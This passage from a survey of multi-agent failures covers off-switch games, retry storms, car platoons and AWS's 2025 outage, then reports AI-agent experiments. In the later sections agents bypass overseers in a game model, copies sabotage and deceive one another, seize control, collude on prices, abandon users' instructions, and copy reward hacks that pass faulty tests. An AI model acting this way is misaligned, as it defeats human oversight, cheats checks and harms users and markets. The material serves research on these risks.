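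In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether this still holds when several agents have the same three options. They call an agent individually corrigible if it likes waiting at least as much as its other options when all the other agents are off. They call a group corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Second, in every Nash equilibrium, each agent must like waiting at least as much as its other options.

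An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives an example with round numbers. Two countries each have an AI agent that responds to cyber threats, and both agents detect a threat to undersea cables. Each cell lists agent 1's payoff first and agent 2's second.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Agent 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
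| Agent 1 is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, because it gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. The same is true of agent 2 when agent 1 is off, so both are individually corrigible. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither wants to change. But if agent 2 acts, agent 1 does better to act as well, because it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both acting is therefore a second equilibrium, in which the agents bypass their overseers and each gets half as much as if both had waited. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each agent expects the other to do. If the other agent will either act or wait, acting is the better choice when the probability that the other acts is above two thirds.

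Rivalry between the countries explains much of that result. The published version shows that the failure can also arise with one overseer and a shared payoff. In its example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can approve or cancel both. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and the joint profit is 0.4 times the profit of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times that of campaign 2. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's, each with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly.

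If the other agent were off, each would slightly prefer waiting, worth 0.49 to it, to launching, worth 0.48. Now suppose that both are on and both wait. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting but 0.41 from launching, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 has no reason to switch back, because waiting would now give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. By launching first, an agent prevents the manager from running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

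The manager's fallibility is essential here. If the manager always picked the best option, neither agent would ever do worse by waiting, whatever it believed. Agrawal and colleagues describe fallibility with a number β, which is 0 for a perfect judge and grows as the manager's choices become more random. A single agent with a normally distributed belief (mean μ, standard deviation σ) is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, as in the advertising example, the limit on |μ| is 0.5.

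Agrawal and colleagues also found a case in which individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group, whatever their number and beliefs. This happens when the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs. The other agents' contributions are then the same whichever option an agent takes, so they cancel out of its decision. Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge". For example, if running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15 on top of the sum, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55 if the other launches. That is above the limit, so it launches as well.

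How much this matters depends on how the payoffs combine. With the extra 0.15, an agent that expects only 0.2 from its campaign still waits, so a margin of safety helps. The shared budget is more damaging. Agents tested alone are corrigible up to an expected profit of 0.5, but by the paper's condition, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each expects a profit above 0.3 from its own campaign and an equal loss from the other's.

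These results apply to idealised agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. Whether language-model agents reason this way is an empirical question, but the results give testers a reason to check whether an agent still accepts correction when it expects others to act without permission.

### When separately learned policies combine safely

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, state two conditions under which conclusions about the parts do hold for the whole when policies are learned. They studied teams whose objective changes after deployment, such as traffic lights that should maximise throughput at rush hour and reduce queues at other times. Retraining for each new objective takes a lot of resources, so each agent keeps a library of policies and reuses them.

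The library uses successor features, which store what a policy is expected to achieve without fixing how much each outcome matters. For a traffic light, the features might be cars let through and minutes of delay. The successor features ψ are the expected future totals of these quantities, with later ones counting for less. A new objective is a list of weights w, and the value of a policy is the dot product ψ·w, the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. A single agent can compare all its stored policies this way and take the action with the highest predicted value. An established theorem guarantees that the result is never worse than the best policy in the library, and this is all that "safe" means in the paper.

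In a team, each agent can apply the same method to its own library. Zhao and Li proved that the guarantee survives if two conditions hold:

- **Selection alignment.** If each agent separately picks an action that belongs to some best joint action, the combination is itself a best joint action.
- **Value validity.** Each agent's stored forecasts remain correct when its teammates switch to other policies.

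The doorway example violates selection alignment because it is equally good for either robot to go first, and if the robots choose separately, both can go or both can wait. A shared rule that only A may go first would leave one best joint action and restore alignment.

Value validity can fail even when alignment holds. Zhao and Li constructed a task with two agents and two stages, in which each agent's reward depends only on its own actions and the shared situation. The best policy in the library earns the team 287 points. Agent 1 picks the action with the highest forecast, 134 points, but that forecast assumes agent 2 will act as it did in the library. Agent 2 picks a different action based on its own forecast, which takes the team to a different second stage. Agent 1 gets 93 points and agent 2 gets its forecast 175, for a total of 268. This is worse than the best stored policy but better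 than the other one, which earns 213. The example therefore falls short of the claim in the paper's abstract that results can be worse than every stored policy.

Validity is certain if no agent's actions affect another agent's situation or reward. To test what happens as agents begin to interfere, researchers had two agents gather resources from an overlapping area on a five-by-five grid and varied the probability of a collision when both headed for the same cell. The table gives the average team score over 40 steps.

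| Collision probability | Each agent chooses for itself | The whole team switches together | Learned coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
| 25% | 30.0 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| 75% | 13.7 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| 100% | 7.1 | 31.2 | 31.2 |

Agents that chose separately scored best when collisions were impossible and by far the worst when collisions were certain. The stored features did not include the collision penalty, so the forecasts could not account for it. When the agents wanted different areas, they scored about 38 at every setting by choosing separately, compared with about 23 by switching together.

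Switching the whole team to one jointly trained policy is always safe in Zhao and Li's sense, because every agent's teammates then behave as its forecasts assume. But the team can only repeat what it has already learned together, and suppliers who have never cooperated have no jointly trained policies to switch to. The learned coordinator, which chooses a stored policy for each agent, did nearly as well as the better of the two fixed methods at every setting. Zhao and Li also used it for 196 traffic lights in a simulation of Manhattan. It needed information only from neighbouring junctions while running, but they had first trained it on the whole network, which requires someone with access to every agent.

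## Feedback, overload and deadlock

Spera's model of pooled capabilities leaves out time, but many group failures depend on when and how strongly agents react to one another. In these failures, the agents often follow rules that a sensible engineer would write, and simple arithmetic is enough to explain how those rules cause problems in combination.

### Two booksellers

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, written by the biologist Michael Eisen in April 2011, describes how a member of his laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies was priced at $1,730,045.91. A day later, both new copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million.

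Eisen worked out the two sellers' rules by watching the page. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make some business sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more.

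Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684, an increase of about 27%. Eisen's figures fit this rate well. Bordeebook's price was 3,536,675.57 dollars at the end of the second day, and eight more rounds bring it to 23.7 million, the peak on 18 April. Eisen doesn't give a starting price. If it was 100 dollars, reaching the peak would take ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52 rounds, or about seven and a half weeks at one round a day.

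Against a rival with a fixed price, either program changes its price once and then stops, so testing it this way would reveal no fault. When the two programs respond to each other, whether prices rise or fall depends on the product of their factors, which neither seller chose. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25%, the product would have been 0.95, and both prices would have fallen towards zero.

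On 19 April profnath's price fell to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook's followed to 134.97. Resetting a price does not remove the feedback loop. With the same factors, prices would have returned to their peak within 51 rounds, whereas an upper limit in either program would have stopped the climb permanently. The slow repricing also gave people weeks to notice. Two programs that repriced once a second would have raised the price from 100 dollars to 23 million in under a minute.

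### Amplification along a line of cars

The booksellers' disturbance kept coming back to them, whereas a disturbance in a line of cars travels backwards, and each car responds only to the one in front. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts speed to keep a set gap. A line of cars using ACC, called a platoon, is string stable if no disturbance grows as it passes from car to car.

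A car's gain is the size of its speed swing divided by that of the car ahead. A driver would hardly notice a gain of 1.1, but over 20 cars it multiplies the swing by 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7, so a dip of 5 miles per hour at the front becomes a dip of about 34. With a gain of 0.9, the same dip would shrink to 0.6 miles per hour.

A car can behave perfectly well behind a steady leader and still have a gain above 1. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review of the subject, give the conditions for a simple model. The car's acceleration is

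(1/τ) × [(Δx − ℓ)/T − v]

where Δx is the distance to the car ahead, ℓ the length of a vehicle, v the car's speed, T the time gap it aims for and τ the time it takes to adjust. Behind a leader at constant speed, the car settles down for any positive T and τ. The platoon is string stable only if T is at least 2τ. Take a gap of 1.5 seconds and an adjustment time of 1.3 seconds. Every car passes the test with a steady leader, yet each one amplifies a speed wave that repeats every 13 or 14 seconds by a factor of 1.1.

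Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019). They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving behind a lead car, fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and found all seven string unstable. They also put seven cars of one model in a line behind a leader. When the leader slowed by 6 miles per hour, the slowdown grew to 25 miles per hour by the last car, where the adaptive cruise control switched itself off. Each car amplified the slowdown by an average factor of 1.23. Korbmacher and colleagues give the final slowdown as 19 miles per hour, which would make the factor 1.18.

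Later tests also found instability. In Sweden in 2020, five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and were clearly unstable, as were ten cars tested in Hungary in 2021, though less detail is given for those. On public roads, a team led by Knoop found that platoons of more than three or four ACC cars became too unstable to be safe when speeds oscillated. Longer time gaps between cars improved stability. According to the review, the systems respond slowly because manufacturers tune them for a smooth ride. This tuning benefits the passengers in each car but harms the traffic behind. Most of these tests involve cars that are several years old, but Korbmacher and colleagues still described commercial systems as string unstable in 2025.

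*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) warns against concluding from these results that ACC is worse than human driving, since human drivers may be string unstable as well. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track and a traffic jam formed even though the track had no obstacle on it.

If a car with a gain of 0.5 replaces one of the 20 cars with a gain of 1.1, the last car's swing falls from 6.7 to 1.1¹⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 3.1 times the original. Cars ahead of the replacement do not benefit. To cancel the growth completely, the replacement would need a gain of 0.16, which probably means a gap so long that other drivers would move into it.

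On a circular track, the wave reaches the damping car on every lap, so the product of the gains determines the outcome, as it did for the booksellers. If 20 drivers each have a gain of 1.02, the wave grows by 49% per lap. Adding one car with a gain of 0.6 makes it shrink by 11% per lap instead. In an experiment by Stern and colleagues (2018), 21 cars drove in a circle until stop-and-go waves appeared. When one car switched to automatic control with a long time gap to the car ahead, the traffic became noticeably smoother.

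Mixed traffic can also remove string stability. In simulations by Bose and Ioannou, ACC cars were string stable in a platoon of only ACC cars but had difficulty remaining so among human drivers. A manufacturer that tests only a platoon of its own cars therefore cannot assume they will be string stable in the other platoons they join.

### Overload that outlives its cause

A busy server can collapse and stay down after the original problem is gone. Bronson and colleagues named such events metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger ends. Brooker (2021) objected that the paper overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

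The usual feedback loop comes from retries. A client that gets no answer within a time limit, the timeout, sends its request again. This is sensible when a message gets lost, but it makes matters worse when the server is slow. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem in detail, and its presentation slides contain an example that is easy to extend. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Assume that the timeout is one second and that each client retries at most twice.

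| Situation | Capacity per second | New requests | Retries | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Capacity dips | 600 | 700 | 0, rising to 1,400 | 700, rising to 2,100 |
| Capacity returns | 1,000 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| Operators turn away 400 new requests | 1,000 | 300 | 600 at most | 900 at most |

During the dip, the queue grows by 100 requests a second. After six seconds it holds 600, a full second's work, and clients begin to time out. Soon clients send every request three times. When capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second, the load is 2,100, and the server spends its time on requests that have already timed out. New requests wait behind the old ones, time out and produce more retries. The service can therefore no longer handle the 700 requests a second that it handled before the dip.

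Huang and colleagues proved that a system always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. With two retries, the amplification is at most three, so the limit here is 333 requests a second. If the overload also slows the server down, the limit is lower still. Operators rarely stay below such a limit because doing so leaves most of their equipment idle. Above the limit, recovery depends on the trigger's size and duration.

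A small difference in the size or length of a disruption can determine whether a system recovers from overload. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues sent 6,200 requests a second to a database on three servers, with a timeout of three seconds and up to four retries. They then cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. The database did not recover during the 500-second run and completed only about 600 requests a second. It did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds, when the cut was 78%, or when the load was about 30% lower.

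Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable or plausibly metastable failures. A case from inside Twitter brought the total to 22, from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45% of them, and bursts of load about 35%. The outages with a known length lasted from about ten minutes to 73.5 hours. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were metastable. These figures do not show how common metastable failures are, because companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents and often omit the details needed to classify them.

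A server can stay overloaded after a surge even if its normal load is well below its capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5, from clients with a five-second timeout and five retries. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server recovered if its queue could hold only 35 requests but stayed overloaded if it could hold 150, although the larger queue might seem the more cautious choice. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every answer arrives too late, while a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so every request that gets in is answered in time.

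Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a busier server with the same capacity of 10 requests a second, a load of 9.5 requests a second, a nine-second timeout and three retries. A 200-second burst filled the queue, which was still full 600 seconds after the burst ended. The system recovered quickly when the load was cut to 8 requests a second, although recovery is guaranteed only below 2.5, the capacity divided by the four attempts each request can make. Staying below that limit is therefore safe, but an operator may be able to turn away far fewer requests than it requires. In the textbook model of a single queue without retries, the queue drains if requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them and grows if they arrive faster. With retries, the same load can sustain either a short queue or a full one.

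### Components that each try to recover

Engineers call this collapse a retry storm, and it is one case of a wider pattern. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider components that each return to a good state on their own as long as their surroundings behave well. For example, a server works through its queue, and a client retries until it has its answers. They proved that a metastable failure requires a cycle in which each component's attempt to recover can push the next one away from its good state. Such a cycle does not make failure certain, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components act.

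This suggests less drastic remedies than turning customers away. The server can keep retries in a separate queue and answer new requests first, or clients can wait longer after each failed attempt. Both remedies change only the timing of retries. In a system with many owners, the server's owner can add the queue without anyone else's cooperation, but longer waits need the cooperation of every client, including any AI agent that resubmits a job whenever it gets no reply.

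The pattern also covers failures that do not look like overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues analysed an incident at a large gaming platform, where a manager program kept a minimum number of servers active. It checked for a regular signal from each one, put silent servers to sleep and woke others to replace them. After some servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their signals on time. The manager put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. Once awake, the replacements had to handle the whole load alone, so they also failed to send their signals and the manager put them to sleep too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

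The redesigned manager delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake. The delay must exceed the waking time plus the interval between checks, so if waking takes 60 seconds and the manager checks every 10, it must wait more than 70. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that this works from any starting state, assuming, for simplicity, that servers stop missing signals as soon as enough of them are active. They proved this for a model of the incident and do not report a trial on the platform.

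Designers may not know that a cycle exists, particularly when it runs through something that no program represents. In another incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, so a temperature controller put it to sleep. The load balancer, which distributes work, treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The two programs interacted through the processor's temperature, which neither included in its messages to the other.

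### Races, deadlock and unwanted synchronisation

Some failures arise without amplification, from bad timing when agents use a shared resource. In a race, the result depends on which of several actions happens first, and nobody has fixed their order. Suppose two agents read a stock level of 10, each removes one item, and each writes back 9. The stock is now 8, but the record shows 9, even though both agents followed their instructions. Races are hard to find in tests because the harmful order may be very rare. If it occurs once in ten million updates, it will still occur about three times a year in a service that makes one update a second.

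Deadlock occurs when agents wait for each other in a circle. For example, four robots deadlock at a crossing divided into four cells if each occupies one cell and is waiting to move into the next. Allowing at most three robots to enter prevents this, because one cell is always free and the robot behind it can move. Making all agents claim resources in the same order also prevents deadlock. The seat-reservation program described earlier would never have locked up if both types of process had claimed the payment before the seat. Both remedies are easy to implement, but every participant must follow them, so vehicles from different makers must first adopt the same rule.

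Unwanted synchronisation occurs when agents that could act at different times act at the same time. For example, if 600 robots each report to a server once a minute, and their reports are evenly spread, the server receives 10 a second and can handle 50. After a power cut, all the robots restart together and 600 reports arrive in the same second. If each robot waits five seconds for an answer, only 250 get one in time. If the other 350 retry after the same fixed pause, their reports arrive together again, whereas random pauses would spread them out. Agents can also synchronise without a shared shock. Floyd and Jacobson, cited by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, showed that routers can synchronise merely by exchanging messages and then overload the network.

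### The AWS outage of October 2025

Several of these mechanisms occurred one after another at AWS in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the problems in its Northern Virginia region lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 p.m. the next day.

The failure started with a race condition in the system that updates DynamoDB's network addresses. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend, and programs find it through DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. One component regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three independent copies of a second component, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans, so updates continue if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place.

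That evening, unusual delays held up one Enactor after it had checked for plans newer than its own, say plan 10. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan, say plan 20, and began to delete plans that were long out of date. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced plan 20 with plan 10. The clean-up then deleted plan 10, which was now in use, and this left the address with no entries. The inconsistent state also prevented every Enactor from applying a later plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Checking for newer plans, deleting old ones and running spare copies are all good practice.

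Engineers restored the directory by 2:25 in the morning, but a second failure had built up. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, a time-limited claim that it must renew, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. The system tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Recovery stalled until engineers began, at 4:14, to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. All leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original fault was fixed. The events match the pattern that Huang and colleagues looked for, although AWS does not use the word metastable or publish queue lengths.

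The backlog caused a third failure. New virtual machines came into service before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed. The checking system kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This increased the system's load and delayed further checks, which led to the automatic removal of more capacity. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

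After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide until it could fix the race, and announced a limit on how much capacity failed health checks may remove. It could do this because it owned every component. The Enactors were copies of one program, so the outage provides little evidence about the effects of differences between makers. The same race could happen in a system with several owners, but no single team could have inspected all the logs, restarted the managers and switched off the health checks within a day.

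### What one agent can measure

The mechanisms combine gain, which makes each reaction larger than its cause; delay, which makes agents act on old information; and a shared resource, which lets agents affect one another without direct contact. Each mechanism involves something that a single participant could record.

| Mechanism | Main ingredients | Local measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
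| Repricing loop | Gain | Own price divided by own price one round earlier | Stays above 1 |
| Unstable platoon | Gain, delay | Own speed swing divided by that of the car ahead | Above 1 |
| Retry storm | Gain, delay, shared server | Waiting time in the queue, and share of retries | Wait approaches the clients' timeout |
| Race | Delay, shared record | Version in place when writing, compared with the version checked | The two differ |
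| Deadlock | Shared resources | Time spent waiting while holding a resource | Far longer than usual |
| Synchronisation | Shared resource | Busiest second compared with the average | Far above what chance would produce |

Measurements of gain are the most useful because they can reveal a problem while the disturbance is still small. Either bookseller could have found the ratio of 1.27 in its own price history when the book still cost 200 dollars. Someone has to record the ratio, however, because a price or a speed can look normal for many rounds while it grows.

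Recognising the other problems depends more on information held elsewhere in the system. A server can measure how long requests wait, but its owner may not know the timeouts that other firms have set in their clients. A synchronised burst is visible only at the shared resource, because each sender has access only to its own message. Deadlock is the hardest for a single agent to recognise. A robot that has waited for five minutes may be part of a closed circle of waiting robots or behind a slow partner, and finding out which requires tracing who is waiting for whom through the other robots.

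## Difference, sameness and imitation among AI agents

The two booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, which an outsider could work out from the prices. A language-model agent has no simple rule like this, and its next action depends on everything it has read since the task began, including messages from other agents. Groups of these agents can fail because they learned different conventions, because they all make the same choice, or because they copy one another. Making the agents more alike helps with the first problem but worsens the second.

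### Which side to pull over to

Drivers should all move to the same side when an ambulance approaches from behind. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training each further on a narrow set of examples. One copy learned the US rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left. In each simulation, an emergency vehicle came up behind them on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in words, and each driving model chose an action, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if their moves blocked the emergency vehicle.

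The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while unspecialised copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 (5%). A simple model shows why competence made failure more likely. In it, each car independently follows its own rule with probability q and otherwise goes to the other side. Cars with the same rule block the road when exactly one breaks it, which has probability 2q(1 − q). Cars with opposite rules block it when both obey or both disobey, which has probability q² + (1 − q)².

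| Each car follows its own rule | Road blocked, same rule | Road blocked, opposite rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 87% | 23% | 77% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% |

Once cars follow their rule more than 50% of the time, following it more reliably helps among cars that share the rule and does equal harm among cars with the opposite rule. A maker that tests only its own cars will see the benefit but not the harm. The unspecialised models presumably did well because copies of one model tend to make the same choice.

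The researchers did not report a test with two US-trained models, so some of the failures could have come from fine-tuning itself. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model that knew which country it was in would probably do better. But agents cannot always learn each other's conventions in time. Two purchasing agents that read the date 03/04 differently may not discover the mismatch until a delivery fails to arrive.

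Discussion does not always settle such differences. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to plan a festival with incompatible cultural requirements, such as silence at midday and a large midday performance. A fourth agent scored their agreement from 0 to 10 after each of ten rounds, with 8 as the target. When the fourth agent only summarised the discussion, one of the three runs reached the target, and only occasionally. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs passed the target early and stayed above it. These scores probably overstate the benefit, because the same agent proposed the compromises and scored the agreement.

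### Thirty agents, one name

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which agents are too alike. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. When agents had to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

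Similar behaviour among agents can cause worse problems than duplicate names, such as exhausting a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This resembles a retry storm, but no fault or burst of traffic was needed to trigger it. Each agent had found the same way to get ahead, which stopped working once they all used it. A shared forum could let agents agree on a protocol, though Anthropic adds that this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

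Sameness among agents can also weaken competition. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market, gave them identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Agents can match prices without an agreement, since each copy may conclude separately that undercutting would start a price war. Removing the private channel is therefore not enough to restore competition, which is a reason to consider institutional remedies as well.

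Copies do not always collude. Huang and colleagues ran a similar market with three sellers and public messages, and counted a run as collusive if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed high. Collusion occurred in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when the instructions added a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance.

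### What each agent knows

Copies of one model can hold different information, but they do not always use it well together. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and the facts showing that the other was better were each known to only one agent. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

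A related experiment tested the opposite skill. An agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting or more sceptical would help with one task and hurt with the other, because a lone dissenter may be the only one who knows the truth or the only one lying. The Mythos 5 results suggest that a model can improve at both tasks.

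Copies of the same model can also come to behave differently. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise, and groups running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. About half of the groups' finds lay outside the parts the separate agents searched, and inside those parts the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so the same model found different flaws when its copies worked together.

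### Three copies with incompatible tasks

People can also bring copies of one model into conflict by giving them different instructions. Anthropic tested this after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of a model worked on a shared machine, and each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, but the three were incompatible. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

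Agents of every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or did not end. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

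The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent took control by force and later gave it back, so an overseer who checked only the final state would have missed the worst behaviour. A truce may also fail the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for a performance measure that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. In many of the successful truces, the agents asked a human to step in. This seems better, because only the users can decide which instruction to set aside.

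### Ten agents worth one and a half

Copies can also fail together without interacting. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this monoculture collapse. Agents that run on the same or similar models share blind spots, so a backup may fail on the same input as the agent it is meant to replace.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this matters. They gave small open models questions about popular misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and recorded which questions each agent got wrong. The correlation ρ between two agents' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both agents always fail on the same questions. If every pair among N agents has the same correlation, the group is worth this many independent agents:

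N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Copies of the same model had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.68, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This equivalent number approaches 1/ρ as copies are added, so even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. In a simulated betting market, ten copies of one model answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine copies brought no large benefit.

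Training explains part of the correlation. Developers usually adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this step, and found that the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The subject matter may have inflated all these figures, because models probably learned the same misconceptions from the same texts.

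Shared errors are more dangerous when agents act on a common environment. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies simulated financial markets, in which agents' trades change the prices that all of them see next. Independent errors largely cancel out as the number of agents grows, but shared errors do not, and they can compound as agents respond to the changed prices.

Agents that agree may have started out alike or may have influenced one another. Fadel et al. (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated these causes by also running the same agents alone for the same number of rounds. Drift in the solo runs comes from the model, so only the additional drift in the group comes from interaction.

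### Copying a cheat

Vaid (2026) tested imitation directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid registered the designs and predictions beforehand, then ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four fifths of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

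Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with visible tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated although the record was still empty. The cause was the statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the statement. Teammates' behaviour therefore cannot explain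 the cheating in the first round, but it had a large effect afterwards. The table's results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several of the experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
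| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat without a label and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed their behaviour so much. They may also copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass a faulty test that every honest program fails, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Both effects probably operate, so a reviewer who rejects a cheat but leaves it in the record removes the permission, but agents can still learn the method.

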